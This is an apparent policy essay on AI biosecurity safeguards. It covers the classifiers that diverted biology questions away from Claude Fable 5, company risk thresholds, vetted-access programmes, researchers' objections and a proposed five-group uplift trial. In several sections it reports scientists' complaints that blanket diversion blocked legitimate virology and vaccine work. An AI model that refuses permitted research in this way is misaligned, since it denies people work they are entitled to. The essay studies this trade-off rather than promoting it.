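Anthropic gives live vaccines as an example of the overlap, since scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for their research.

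These safeguards sort questions by subject, so they cover troubleshooting as well as instructions, but they may reduce troubleshooting help less than they seem to. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, and it scored only slightly higher than Opus 5 on the virology troubleshooting test. A person diverted to Opus 5 would probably get diagnoses nearly as good, unless Opus 5's own classifiers intervened. The diversion may matter more for the complicated tasks on which Fable 5 can outperform experts.

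### Materials and hidden programmes

If neither kind of help matters much, the best safeguards are those that also work against programmes that don't use AI, such as controls on dangerous materials and equipment, and screening of customers' orders by DNA manufacturers. Anthropic supported stronger screening in 2025, partly because cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment had weakened barriers that used to protect people without anyone having to act. This should concern the third camp, whose argument assumes that the other obstacles remain.

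Intelligence work and policing also matter, because they can slow a project even when they don't find it. Fear of a raid made Aum Shinrikyo dismantle its facilities, and secrecy made state programmes inefficient. AI companies might help with detection. Anthropic argues that providers see activity that governments don't, because researchers inadvertently reveal sensitive work to a model. On this view, the company's records could do more good than its refusals. Refusals can also make detection harder, because people who are refused may move to a service that nobody is watching.

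Records can also fail to reveal a weapons aim. Most of the thousands of scientists at Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their messages wouldn't have revealed its real purpose. Purchasing is hard to spot too. In the September cases, each of the Russia-based buyer's requests, such as asking for a price or looking up a supplier, seemed mundane.

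### What the thresholds count

The companies' thresholds distinguish between users with different skills and between known and new weapons, but not between instructions and troubleshooting. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework drew a similar line, though OpenAI may have changed the wording since.

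| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a rare specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| OpenAI, "High" (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help in creating known threats |
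| OpenAI, "Critical" (2025) | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person |

Anthropic's novel threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have the specialist skills the team would need, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world that had only the best AI models of 2023.

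The work listed in that threshold includes "verification and validation", alongside designing the agent and spreading it. This is the closest either Anthropic threshold comes to naming a kind of help, but it is one stage of a weapons project and has no separate limit. A model that could only check results might meet the threshold if checking was the only work the team lacked a specialist for.

Counting every kind of help together is sensible, because a threshold should depend on how likely the person is to succeed. But planning trials end before anything can fail. If a model contributes mostly after a failure, a company that relied mainly on these trials could miss most of that contribution and put the model below a threshold.

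Anthropic's safeguards are already stricter than its novel threshold requires. Its policy promises to extend existing protections to more uses once a model reaches that threshold. In September the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, but restricted access to the model's research biology abilities anyway. It has also added classifiers for conventional weapons, including high-yield explosives.

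### Vetting the user

When dangerous and harmless questions look alike, a company can check who is asking. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer help with advanced biology. It argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so a classifier can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm. It also wants information about accounts and institutions, and wants to retain some data to look for misuse.

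Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists get access to Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. By November, the programmes also offered vetted organisations the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An older plan, still listed on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), was to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work.

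Vetting users suits the troubleshooting view best. On the instructions view, a narrow block would protect most people with few drawbacks, and vetting would add a lot of paperwork. But vetting is weakest against the people who, on the troubleshooting view, may gain most from a model. A trained scientist at a respected institution is likely to pass, and the FBI blamed such a scientist for the 2001 anthrax letters. Biopreparat's staff would have been even harder to screen out, since many could have described their work honestly while helping a weapons programme.

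### Objections from researchers and critics

The main complaint from scientists is that safeguards hinder legitimate work because of a danger it didn't create. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash when Fable 5 came out, after AI researchers learned that it would reroute questions about biology and chemistry. In August Anthropic confirmed that researchers in both fields would still have to use its Opus models, even as it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. This could delay a company working on a vaccine, which would harm biosecurity as well as science.

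Vetted access will reduce this burden, but probably unevenly. Large American organisations are well placed to be verified early, while scientists abroad and in small laboratories may wait longer. Anthropic says rare-disease projects affected by its biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions.

Other critics think the safeguards depend too much on goodwill. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the September cases, and argues that there are "no legal guardrails" against harmful use. That is slightly too strong, because SB 53, a California law mentioned in Anthropic's policy, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, though it doesn't specify which biology questions to block. Gounder also sees gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research, the protections that matter most according to the third view.

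Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and has issued nine versions since September 2023, including one in May 2026 that revised the threshold for novel weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company promises to keep its existing protections at the chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's more ambitious recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to them alone.

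Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for government review of new models to replace today's voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. In a survey they cite of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would within two to three years. The experts' chief concern was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. These are informed opinions, and they don't specify which kind of help would lower the barrier.

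Regulators conducting a legal review would face the same gap in the evidence. They could require a company to test its model, but they would have to decide whether a planning trial, a written test or laboratory work counted as proof of danger.

### A trial with five groups

A laboratory trial could measure the effect of each kind of help separately by controlling when participants can use a model. It would need only harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk cells. Researchers would give everyone internet access, the same materials and the same number of weeks, and randomly assign them to one of five groups.

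| Group | Help before the first attempt | Help after a recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | Internet | Internet |
| Written instructions | Internet and a fixed written procedure | The same |
| Model for planning only | Internet and a model | Internet and notes from the planning stage |
| Model after failure only | Internet | Internet and a model |
| Full access | Internet and a model | Internet and a model |

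The written procedure shows how much a good document helps people who have no one to answer their questions. If they did as well as people who planned with a model, blocking models would achieve little once somebody had published such a document.

The other four groups cover every combination of having or not having a model before the first attempt and after a failure. If instructions contribute most, the planning group should do about as well as the group with full access. If troubleshooting contributes most, the after-failure group should start badly and catch up. If neither matters, all the groups should finish about level, at least on that task.

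If staff told participants that an attempt had failed, they would be doing part of the participants' validation. Participants should say whether they think an attempt worked, and get access to the model only after reporting a failure. An assessor would keep a separate record to show how many failures participants missed. Staff would also have to check that each first attempt was genuine, because participants might spoil one quickly to get the model sooner.

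The kinds of help the two groups got would still overlap somewhat. Someone in the planning group could ask what might go wrong, and someone in the after-failure group could ask for a completely new procedure. Researchers would still count the first as instructions and the second as troubleshooting, but they could read the conversations afterwards to see what kind of advice people got.

The trial should report success after each attempt as well as at the end. Active Site didn't publish a figure for success after the first attempt. The trial should also leave time for many attempts, since a short trial would favour instructions over troubleshooting.

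### How many people it would take

If Active Site's cell culture results (55.3% with the internet alone and 68.8% with models) were the true success rates, a new trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A trial the size of Active Site's would have about a 40% chance.

The usual formula for sample size divides a measure of the random variation in the two success rates by the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. This is a serious problem here because the trial is meant to divide the gain into parts. If help with planning and help after a failure each supplied half of the 13.5 points, the trial would have to detect gains of less than seven points.

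| What the trial has to detect | Gain | People per group | People in five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access against internet alone | 13.5 points | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| The same gain, allowing for four comparisons | 13.5 points | About 290 | About 1,400 |
| One kind of help, comparing two groups | 6.75 points | About 830 | About 4,200 |
| One kind of help, combining groups | 6.75 points | About 400 | About 2,000 |

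The second row uses a stricter test because the trial would compare four groups with the internet group. The last row makes better use of the same people by combining groups. To measure the value of planning help, researchers can compare the two groups that had it with the two that had no model before the first attempt, leaving out the group with written instructions. This works well only if planning help adds about as much for people who also have troubleshooting help as for those who don't. The examples in earlier sections suggest that the two kinds of help reinforce each other, and testing for that would take even more people.

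These sample sizes are probably too low, since gains that look promising in a small trial often shrink in a larger one. Researchers could recruit fewer participants by giving everyone a reasoning test before the trial, balancing the groups by score, and measuring how quickly people succeed as well as whether they do.

Even a trial with 1,000 participants would be expensive. Active Site scheduled 156 hours per person, which would come to 156,000 hours for 1,000 people. If the $1.9 million cost of its trial rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $12 million. Righetti, writing for METR, says most of the cost is fixed, which would make a larger trial cheaper per person. But Righetti's example is adding another model for people who have already joined, whereas extra people need wages, materials and bench space. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people able to run such trials.

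### What the trial would still miss

Participants in the trial wouldn't have to hide what they were doing. Researchers could forbid them to ask other people for help, as Active Site did with online forums, but couldn't reproduce the fear of arrest, which may stop people from making the repeated attempts that troubleshooting depends on.

The trial would also supply participants with materials. If obtaining the right ones is the main obstacle, the trial could find a large uplift that would make little difference outside the laboratory. Anthropic lists access to materials and the persistence of the people involved among the things its planning trials leave out, and a trial of paid volunteers in a supplied laboratory would provide little more evidence about either. Like the earlier studies, the trial couldn't show whether a model leads more people to start a project.

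Teamwork is easier to add. Researchers could give each member of a three-person team one part of a harmless project and have them hand results to each other. But if success were measured by team, each group would need 200 teams, or 600 people, instead of 200 people. A few months of cooperation would also be a poor substitute for the years that specialists in state programmes needed to learn from each other.

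Studying beginners on a standard task also teaches us little about trained people working on something new. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts now, but expects these to be much harder because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

A trial might also understate what a model can do, because participants may be slow to learn to use it well and other companies may later build tools that make it more useful. Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and filling the gaps with written tests. Righetti also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since classifiers can take months to develop. This plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for copies people have already downloaded to their own computers.
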